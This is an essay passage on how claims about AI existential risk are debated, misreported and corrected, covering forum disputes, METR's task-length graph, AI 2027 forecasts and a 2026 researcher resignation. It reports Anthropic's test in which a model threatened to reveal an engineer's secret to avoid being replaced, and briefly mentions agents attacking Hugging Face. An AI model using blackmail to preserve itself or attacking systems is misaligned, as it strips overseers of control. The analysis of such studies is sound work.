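In June 2022, Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives more than forty reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, wrote the best-known reply. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) begins with 19 points of agreement, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. Christiano later explained that he put these first partly so that nobody would think he was saying everything was fine. The post then lists 27 disagreements, "mostly stated without argument".

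The first disagreement shows what this format does well. Yudkowsky had argued that alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, has to work on the first critical try because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano agreed, but he thought Yudkowsky kept moving from this to a different claim, that researchers can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before that point. Christiano argued that they can study small-scale versions of the same failures in weaker systems. He worried that nothing forces companies to do this, since they can build profitable products without solving alignment. He therefore thinks the scientific problem is easier than Yudkowsky does, but the institutional problem is at least as bad.

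They also disagreed about recursive self-improvement. Christiano expected AI to get gradually better at AI research, much as human researchers do, with no threshold at which progress takes off. He thought that by the time AI systems could double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to speed up work on safety. In Yudkowsky's stories, an AI tended to improve itself very quickly before it could make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment.

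Much of the rest is about how sure anyone should be. Christiano thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made assertions far stronger than his arguments could support. He argued that if twenty years of thinking had given Yudkowsky unusually good intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people without them, and he offered to make competing forecasts on any questions Yudkowsky chose. He also brought up an old prediction of Yudkowsky's about physicists and the Higgs boson that had turned out to be wrong.

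The comments led Christiano to correct one of his claims. He had written that AI systems might make human work on alignment obsolete well before they had a superhuman understanding of most of the world. A commenter who agreed with almost everything else objected that "obsolete" set a very high bar. Christiano replied, "I agree that my claim is incorrect", and marked the words as retracted in the post, where both the claim and the retraction remain visible. The correction was friendly and concerned a side point, and it didn't bring him and Yudkowsky any closer to agreement.

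Another commenter said they had privately drawn up a similar list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's post appeared. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. Several readers told him that he was part of the reason. One said that his angry posts about other people's useless ideas had discouraged readers from sharing their own. Another thought users who disagreed with him had to meet a much higher standard than users who agreed. These are impressions from people who were annoyed at the time, and the commenter may have had other reasons for keeping the list private. But if they are right, the forum's archive overstates how much its users agree with Yudkowsky, because some of those who disagreed were afraid to post.

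Even regular readers had trouble working out how worried Christiano was. In the comments, he put the risk of losing control to AI at around 20%, and the risk of extinction a bit lower. One reader, who had guessed somewhere between 30% and 90%, was relieved and asked for more people to give numbers. The request is fair, because Christiano's 46 carefully worded points had left a sympathetic reader unsure whether he thought catastrophe was unlikely or close to certain until he gave a rough number.

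### A quarrel on X

Yann LeCun has spent years arguing on X with people who warn of an AI catastrophe. In late October 2023, days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute asked him on the platform for real arguments. LeCun answered that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying". He added that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He warned that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

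LeCun's last point is a serious argument about the concentration of power. But within two posts the subject had moved from whether advanced AI is dangerous to who gains from saying so. Knowing who gains doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning. The exchange was also much easier to report than a technical disagreement would have been, because it involved famous people and an accusation.

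LeCun's reasoning comes across better at length. Koçak and colleagues compared what he told Fridman in one episode with what the far more pessimistic Roman Yampolskiy said in another. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He said that if some AI systems try to manipulate people, everyone will have an assistant at least as clever, which can block the attempt like a spam filter. He also argued that new methods spread quickly through the industry, so nobody should be able to keep a decisive lead for long. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a century or more, while the system kept rewriting itself, and that humanity would get no second chance.

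LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun also argues that every dangerous technology in history has led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy answers that countermeasures are no use if the first disaster causes extinction. This comparison of their arguments is far more useful to an undecided listener than the quarrel on X, and it didn't require the two men to meet.

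It would be unfair to attribute all of the difference to the website, because LeCun was answering a hostile post in one case and a patient interviewer in the other, and he has also made plenty of technical arguments on X. Koçak and colleagues also point out that a live debate might have cleared up some of these disagreements and opened others. Still, the podcast guests were mostly not talking past each other. When the models paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 26% for AI companionship.

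### A newsletter with two audiences

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes the newsletter Interconnects for readers who follow the field closely. In September 2026, after the Anthropic resignation had brought many newcomers to the subject, Lambert (2026) had to address both groups in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, and he made unwelcome points to each.

He thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, a view unwelcome to many insiders but possibly reassuring to newcomers. But he also told people inclined to dismiss the whole subject that AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, deserve serious debate. He complained that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, and credited Evan Hubinger of Anthropic with at least being explicit by writing "kill all humans". He defended the researcher who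 had resigned against people digging into the researcher's personal life. He then wrote that many employees of the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy".

Lambert bases that last remark on his own conversations and on what friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic tell him. People at the laboratories might reply that they are closer to the evidence. He partly concedes this, admitting that many of them have forecast AI's progress better than he did, but he doesn't think their record makes them right about recursive self-improvement. He expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up research but human bottlenecks and the models' weak intuition and creativity limit the gains.

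Lambert also makes clear how sure he is of each claim. He states as fact that the *Wall Street Journal* had the story in advance, but only suspects that advocacy groups knew about the resignation beforehand and had been asked to spread it. Quoting the second claim without "I suspect" would present a guess as fact. Lambert's newsletter depends on paying readers, and one essay that annoys both camps is weak evidence against audience capture, because some writers succeed by annoying both camps.

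### Influence in both directions

Researchers bring ideas to these communities and pick up ideas and habits of speech from them. Executives and scientists who have never posted on LessWrong are now routinely asked for their p(doom), a shorthand from the forums. Lists of dangers may have spread this way too. Lightcone quotes Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 summit, as saying he was surprised that people in China wanted to discuss almost the same set of risks found in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. Clifford said he didn't know how much of this the forums had caused. Chinese and Western researchers had been meeting for years, and people who think hard about the same technology may well come up with similar lists.

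Forum readers also press researchers for dates and probabilities, as Christiano found. Numbers make it possible to check later who was right, and they make it harder to be evasive. But people easily repeat them without the conditions attached. A researcher who gives a probability of 20% on a forum, with a paragraph on what it covers, should expect others to quote the figure without the explanation.

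It is less clear whether these communities reward certainty. Yudkowsky's post had an urgency that more measured writing lacked, and one reader of Christiano's reply thought this did more good than harm. Christiano conceded that Yudkowsky's writing had rhetorical qualities that his own did not. AI 2027 spread widely partly because it gave a definite date and told a concrete story. Lightcone defends that choice, arguing that specific stories are valuable even when some details are wrong. But readers on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's home forum, also warmly received Christiano's post questioning Yudkowsky's confidence, and the moderators promoted it to a wider readership.

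Outsiders may react worse than insiders to certainty. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues that overconfident speakers make listeners feel stupid and give them an excuse to dismiss the speaker. The writer learned this partly from his own failures. He found it surprisingly easy to persuade laypeople that AI could be an existential risk, and surprisingly hard to persuade machine learning experts. After some bad-tempered attempts, he had a calmer talk with a friend who had worked at DeepMind and realised that they had been arguing about the danger when their disagreement was about timing. The friend accepted the risk in principle but thought the technology was thirty years away, if it ever came.

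### What studies of online discussion measured

Most studies of online talk about AI measure its subject or its mood, because software can do both easily. Mood is less informative, because a program that counts emotional words has trouble telling a person who fears AI from one who hopes it will end a terrible disease, since both may use negative words. Manikonda and colleagues used such a count and found the 30 influencers 38% more negative about AI than other users, though positive words still dominated in both groups.

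Qi and colleagues used a language model instead and concluded that technology subreddits were more polarised about AI than others. Polarisation here refers to the tone of the comments, not dislike between two camps. The model's labels roughly matched those of human readers, scoring 0.7 out of 1 on a sample of 200 comments. The team also classed r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of the blog that preceded Astral Codex Ten, as non-technical, alongside a subreddit for stock-market gamblers. Moving it to the technical group might change the comparison. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since one describes Twitter in February 2017 and the other ends in June 2023.

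*Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) examined posts around the 2023 pause letter. The researchers could see the conversation changing as they read the posts, but their sentiment scores didn't pick up the change, so they coded the posts by keyword instead. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that the public "turned negative" on AI if it rests on sentiment scores alone.

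Anthis and colleagues compared the subject matter of 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts with that of 371,312 newspaper articles. The tweets dealt relatively more with social issues such as European law, and the articles with components such as smart-home devices. Existential risk was a separate topic on Twitter, with words like "destroy", "utopia" and "singularity" close together, so people there were already discussing it in the years before the extinction statement. The tweets end on 20 April 2023, shortly before Twitter closed the channel academics had used to collect them, so they do not cover the statement or anything after it. The newspaper articles run to June 2024.

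More recent research is mostly about Reddit and AI products. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracks how Reddit users react to new models and finds that they mostly talk in communities devoted to a single product. About 86% of the posts about OpenAI's models came from r/ChatGPT, and a similar share of those about Anthropic's came from r/ClaudeAI. Headlines about what "Reddit" thinks of a chatbot therefore largely describe the views of that chatbot's users, whose complaints may be about a price rise rather than the risk of extinction.

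*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) comes closer to the subject. It analyses r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, and its authors note that few large studies examine communities where people discuss the risks of AI. But it covers people's struggles with their own chatbot habits as well as fears about the technology. None of these studies follows a single claim about AGI from a forum to X to a newspaper, or counts how many people who saw the claim also saw the correction. For now, the case for forums as the best place to correct an error rests on how the sites work and on examples like Christiano's.

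## How statements about AI risk are misread and misrepresented

To correct a false report about AI risk, people first have to work out who made the error. A reporter may have misunderstood a researcher, or may have accurately quoted one who exaggerated. Sometimes nobody made an error, and two people understand each other but disagree about AI.

### Telling the problems apart

A misreading is an honest mistake about what a statement means. Misrepresentation is presenting a statement or its author in a way that the presenter knows, or could easily have learned, is wrong. The definition includes errors the presenter could easily have caught because otherwise a critic would have to prove that somebody lied. A source exaggerates by claiming more than the evidence supports, and the press may repeat the claim accurately. In a disagreement, both people understand the claim and one of them rejects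 it.

Suppose a researcher writes, "Without better safeguards, AI could cause a catastrophe by 2035", and a newspaper reports that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035. If the reporter skimmed the sentence, that is a misreading. If an editor read the whole sentence and cut the part about safeguards to get a stronger headline, it is misrepresentation. If the researcher herself posted the blunt version to get attention, she exaggerated and the newspaper reported her claim correctly. A colleague who replies that present safeguards are good enough has understood her but disagrees.

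Three questions usually settle which of these has happened:

1. What did the source actually write? If the reporter added nothing and removed nothing important, any overstatement is the source's own.
2. If the reporter did change the meaning, how hard was the error to avoid? Anyone can miss a qualification in an appendix. Cutting it out of a quoted sentence, or repeating the claim after seeing a correction, is misrepresentation.
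3. Would the critic still object to the source's exact words? If so, there is a real disagreement, whatever else went wrong.

The second question is the hardest for outsiders to answer because they can't see what a reporter read or what an editor cut. Unless there is evidence of something worse, it is fairer to assume a misreading.

The first question can show that someone other than the press is at fault. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece whose title asks whether "superintelligence" is getting close, Gebru and Bender accuse AI companies of exaggerating their products' abilities to a press that repeats the claims. They object particularly to the phrase "runaway model", which they think lets a company blame its product for its own failings. They attribute a recent hacking incident to poor security. If they are right, a newspaper that quoted the company accurately still misled its readers. But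 the company could accept every fact about the security failure and still think "runaway" fairly describes what its software did, in which case the dispute is a real disagreement.

### The recurring errors

Most distortions of statements about AI risk follow a few patterns. The examples in this table are invented:

| What the source wrote | What the public read | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "If companies skip safety tests, a serious accident is likely." | Serious AI accident likely, expert warns | Dropped condition |
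| "Here is one way the next five years could go." | Expert predicts the next five years | Scenario read as a forecast |
| "In a simulated office, the model deleted its own records." | AI caught deleting its records | Laboratory test read as an event in the world |
| "I would put the risk at about 20%." | Scientists put the risk at 20% | One person's estimate read as a consensus |
| "People could permanently lose control of their future." | AI could wipe out humanity | "Existential" read as "extinction" |

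The last error also happens in reverse. A speaker may say plainly that AI could kill everyone, and a reporter may soften this to "an existential threat", which is weaker because news stories also use the phrase for lesser problems, such as those of a struggling football club.

Leaving out conditions is especially misleading when a statement contains several probabilities. Suppose an interviewer asks a researcher how likely AI is to cause a permanent loss of human control. She says there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives by 2040, a 30% chance that people lose control of it if it does, and a 50% chance that they never regain control if they lose it. The chance of all three is 60% × 30% × 50%, or 9%. The headline "Researcher sees 30% risk of AI catastrophe" leaves out both the 60% chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and the 50% chance that a loss of control is permanent.

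The researcher gave 30% as the chance of losing control, perhaps temporarily, if AGI arrives. On her figures, the overall chance of losing control is 18%, and the chance of losing it permanently is 9%. The headline's 30% is more than three times her estimate for permanent loss of control, which is the outcome readers will have in mind.

Someone who wanted to reassure the public could misuse the same interview by reporting a 91% chance that everything will be fine. That would be misleading because the 91% includes a 40% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2040 and a 9% chance that people lose control of AI and then recover it. If AGI does arrive by then, she estimates a 15% chance that people permanently lose control.

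Multiplying the estimates is valid only if each one is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The resulting 9% also covers only one route to disaster, so the researcher's total is higher if she thinks terrorists might use AI to cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of it.

### GPT-2: "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news and spam. It immediately released a much smaller version and described the decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

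The story most people remember about GPT-2 is that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI was worried about how people might misuse a text generator, but the story made the model itself sound dangerous. It also omitted that OpenAI had released a smaller model, and it presented a tentative precaution as a firm conclusion.

OpenAI responded mostly by changing how it released the model. MIT Technology Review reported that in May the company moved from withholding the model to what it called a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. The February version was 8% of the full size, and the next was about a quarter. In November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, OpenAI released the full model, partly to help people detect text written with it. It said it hoped the process would be a useful test case for future developers.

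Some critics thought OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 was a publicity stunt, but other groups made similar choices at the time. OpenAI reported in its six-month follow-up that Hugging Face had decided not to release a large model based on GPT-2, and that university researchers had held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar system. Many researchers understood OpenAI's reasons but disagreed with it about how to publish research, because they thought secrecy was unnecessary.

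People still cite GPT-2 to show that warnings about AI are overblown. The lack of reported misuse counts against the worry OpenAI expressed, at least for a model that weak, but not against a prediction of catastrophe, which OpenAI hadn't made. OpenAI also later made the history sound slightly neater than it was. In November it wrote of continuing its "original staged release plan", although MIT Technology Review reported that it adopted that plan three months after its first decision.

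### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of safety tests on a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It was given emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the person responsible for the replacement had an embarrassing secret. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the secret unless the company dropped the plan to replace it. Nobody had told it to do so, but the testers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement.

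Anthropic presented this as behaviour in a contrived test. Many headlines put it in the present tense, as something Claude does to engineers who try to switch it off. They left out that it happened in a test and that the engineer was fictional. In June, Anthropic followed up by testing models from several companies, and many of the models behaved similarly. It stressed that the scenarios were artificial and that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

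Readers who learn that the blackmail was staged may feel cheated and dismiss the result, which is also a mistake. The test doesn't show that a model has blackmailed anyone in ordinary use, but it is still a good reason to check the safeguards. Researchers who know exactly how Anthropic designed the test disagree about what it implies for ordinary use. Some see an early sign of what more independent systems might do, while others think the model was completing a story that the testers had practically written for it.

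### METR's graph of task length

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit with about 30 staff, measures what AI systems can do. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), no other data on the AI boom has captured public attention quite like METR's graph of task length. The graph plots each model's "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that AI models "can complete with 50% success rate".

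METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI model several times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

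Public accounts simplified the research on AI progress. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said METR had found that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The newsletter Natural 20 described Claude Opus 4.6's 14.5-hour horizon as nearly two days of expert labour "replaced in a single AI session". In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus criticised an early tweet predicting that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour.

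Coast FM presented a measure of task length as a measure of AI quality. Natural 20 left out that a model with a 14.5-hour horizon should fail about half the time on tasks of that length. It also cited the top of METR's confidence interval, 98 hours, as a further cause for alarm, when an interval that wide mainly means that METR wasn't sure. The tweet applied a result about tidy tasks, most of them in software, to messy work of every kind.

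One of the paper's main authors responded with a list of common misinterpretations, which METR (2026) published in January. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work alone, and models usually finish them much faster. It also doesn't mean that a company can hand over every shorter task, because some work is useless unless it is right 98% of the time. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. Even for software the figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

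"Twice as good" has a further problem. METR's method assumes each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For the AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

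METR's estimate of the rate of progress is more reliable than its time horizon for any single model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that allowing for uncertainty in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while an error as large as the normal variation between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's author had also said that the trend was more important than the exact figure for any model. Newsletters and social media posts still tend to lead with the latest model's time horizon.

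METR is partly responsible for the confusion. It chose hours because they are intuitive, and most people who see "14.5 hours" beside the name of an AI will picture it working for 14.5 hours. Even in its list of corrections, METR describes the horizon as the human labour that models "can replace with a 50% success rate". Without the success rate, that description is close to what Natural 20 told its readers.

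Other critics understood the graph and rejected it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a tiny, biased sample of people. METR had already conceded part of this, including that most of its longer tasks had no human timings. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected in METR's units with figures from OpenAI and Google for AI performance in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is good evidence against using the graph to predict when AI will take over research. Naam's title goes too far, because a graph can be accurate for its own test tasks and still be a poor guide to office work.

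### AI 2027 and its dates

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027 and has two endings, one in which AI kills humanity and one in which people survive. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, presented it to readers of his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027*. In the post, he answered "Sort of no" to his own question about whether the team really thought things would move that fast.

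Alexander explained that Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but that his median had slipped to 2028. The other writers' medians were later still. Alexander suggested treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a fifth of the possibilities were faster. He admitted that the team had kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change".

A forecaster's median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, can be years later than their mode, the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and smaller chances in every later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. A reporter who compares last year's mode with this year's median will see an apparent delay of more than two years even if the forecast hasn't changed.

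The press misreported a forecast in a similar way around the turn of 2026, after the team published a new model. The *Irish Examiner* reprinted a *Guardian* story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story began by reporting that an expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The same sentence correctly explained that Kokotajlo had changed his forecast of when AI would write code by itself, but the word "doom" made a date for automated programming look like a date for the end of the world. *Inc* told readers that he had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", and the *Daily Mirror* offered to reveal "exactly how long is left".

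The AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorts the errors by type. Some outlets implied that the writers had been confident about 2027. Several compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's output. Several also presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site's default settings used the estimates of his colleague Eli Lifland, who expected everything to take longer.

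The reporters were right that the team now expected AGI later. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2028 at the launch to December 2030, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to 2035. The team also conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Context collapse may have contributed, since many newspaper readers, unlike forecasters, don't know the difference between a mode and a median. Most of the errors were therefore probably misreadings. *Inc*'s headline is harder to excuse, because people survive until 2030 even in the scenario's worse ending.

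The format also made the scenario easy to mistake for a prediction. It came with five research appendices and simulation code, which short stories rarely include. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that any individual detail was unlikely, and recalled giving the story's version of the AI's goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. As with the 60%, 30% and 50% above, each added detail makes the whole story less probable, although it may make the story more convincing.

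### Errors in the other direction

Some people took it as good news when Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described him as a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end. But Kokotajlo still gave AGI an even chance of arriving within five years, and he hadn't said the danger was any smaller.

The reassurance didn't last. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved Kokotajlo's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The post's subtitle was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

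In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They left this condition out of the post's full title, according to which the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 after all. A reporter could therefore quote the title accurately and still omit the condition. The omission matters because many people who warn about AI are campaigning for such a slowdown.

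Cautious findings can also sound reassuring. In the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Directly under its headline, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported one of the weakest results, that METR's staff had found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Readers who stopped there would have missed the statement at the end of the article that the newest models had become "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

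Sceptics' views are simplified in this way too. Naam calls AI's real-world abilities impressive, though a reader who sees only his title might conclude that he thinks AI progress is fake. Gebru and Bender reject talk of runaway models because they want companies held responsible for insecure systems, so summarising their view as "critics say AI is harmless" would reverse their argument. People who doubt one danger usually worry about another, and describing them as denying all risk is the same mistake as describing everyone who is worried as predicting extinction.

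### How far corrections reach

METR published its list of misinterpretations on 22 January 2026, five weeks before Coast FM's "twice as good" appeared. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, telling MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". Natural 20's writer summarised some of the magazine's criticism but still presented the 14.5 hours as labour that AI had replaced. This makes an innocent misreading less likely, though the writer may have thought the criticisms weren't important.

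Attempts to correct a misreading can introduce new errors. AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, a short digest on the misreading of METR's work, wrongly describes the graph as a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve. Newsroom America, summarising a later article, reported that the original graph showed task lengths doubling every four months. METR's original figure was about seven months, and four is closer to recent estimates of the faster trend since 2024.

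The same Newsroom America article says a METR study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The article's figure is only slightly higher, but it also omits the range and the fact that AI's share of the acceleration was a guess.

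A correction probably works best where people make the error. The AI 2027 team changed the default settings on its website so that visitors would see Kokotajlo's dates, and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. In May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. These changes help later visitors but not people who have only seen a screenshot.

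Writers share the blame for a misreading they could have foreseen and easily prevented. By that standard, the AI 2027 team was partly at fault for its title, which named a single year even though the scenario's writers mostly expected the events to happen later. Kokotajlo has since said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title. Some readers defend the original because they doubt that a title without a date would have attracted as much attention.

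## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and how they spread

Many of the mistakes people had made in reading AI 2027 and METR's graph recurred in September 2026, within days and before a much larger public. On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

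### The posts

Coxon's statement ran to seven posts. In the third, which became the most famous, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Taken literally, this is a claim about what people in the industry believe. Coxon gave no probability, and someone can believe that something "could" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

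He then tried to explain why people with such fears would keep building advanced AI. He thought many at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. Those at Anthropic had, in his view, but they trusted nobody else to act responsibly and so felt they had to build it first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should be taking.

In the more hopeful sixth post, Coxon wrote that he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination", because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made it more realistic for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. He didn't think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and said that doing so might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models. In the last post, he urged researchers at the laboratories to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on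 with their work.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, quoted the third post 83 minutes after it appeared. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

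Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from other insiders who joined in. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He wrote that he didn't know his probabilities "on literal extinction", but that AI could go badly in several ways and humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid them all at the present pace.

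By 10 September, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and Coxon's third post had 24.1 million. Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon's opening post had passed 150 million that day. It reached 169 million by 13 September. The blogger paddo (2026) calculated in *I Agree With Jacob* that this was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

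These figures overstate how many people read the argument. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several views and may have scrolled past without reading. The third post had about a sixth as many views as the first, which suggests most people who saw the announcement never opened the thread. Wolfe's careful post had 506,000 views, about one-eightieth of Hubinger's. Hubinger had the more striking job title and posted first, so Wolfe's caution may not be the only reason for the gap.

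### Into the news

The *Wall Street Journal*, with which Coxon had arranged an exclusive story, reported the resignation first. By about 3:30 the next morning, New York time, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan. Three hours later, the news site Semafor covered the story in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), which linked to the *Journal*'s report.

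On the evening of 9 September, Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he was scared of AI being used to make itself more intelligent, and less worried about what today's models can do. The same day, Geoffrey Hinton said on the BBC that it was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at 10% (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). This was no higher than the 10–20% he had given in 2024. Paul Christiano, whose forum dispute with Yudkowsky had left readers unsure how worried he was, now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

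The story also reached people who don't follow technology. The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, is in a group chat with other reporters, most of whom don't cover AI. An arts reporter there asked her for thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". No warning about AI had come up in the chat before.

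### What the public version kept and lost

Most readers met these statements as a single warning. They differed in almost every respect that matters for judging them later:

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | AI's builders believe it "could" happen |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
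| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | Within a decade | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | The very near term | "Meaningful risk" |
| Wolfe | Literal extinction | None given | Didn't know |

Blending the warnings produced claims that nobody had made. In paddo's summary, Hubinger put the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade". Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, which is about six years earlier. Zeteo listed Wolfe among nine experts warning that AI "Could Kill Us All Very Soon", although he had declined to put a probability on extinction. The Semafor headline about a "human extinction warning" also covered Christiano, who was talking about losing control, which people might survive.

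A more common change was to leave out whose belief it was. Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) had a headline that attributed the prediction to Coxon alone and called it an "alarming rant". *Fortune* put a similar headline on Forlini's article, though she quoted the full sentence underneath. Coxon plainly shares his colleagues' fear, but the omission matters because he was in a much better position to report what they believe than to know whether they are right.

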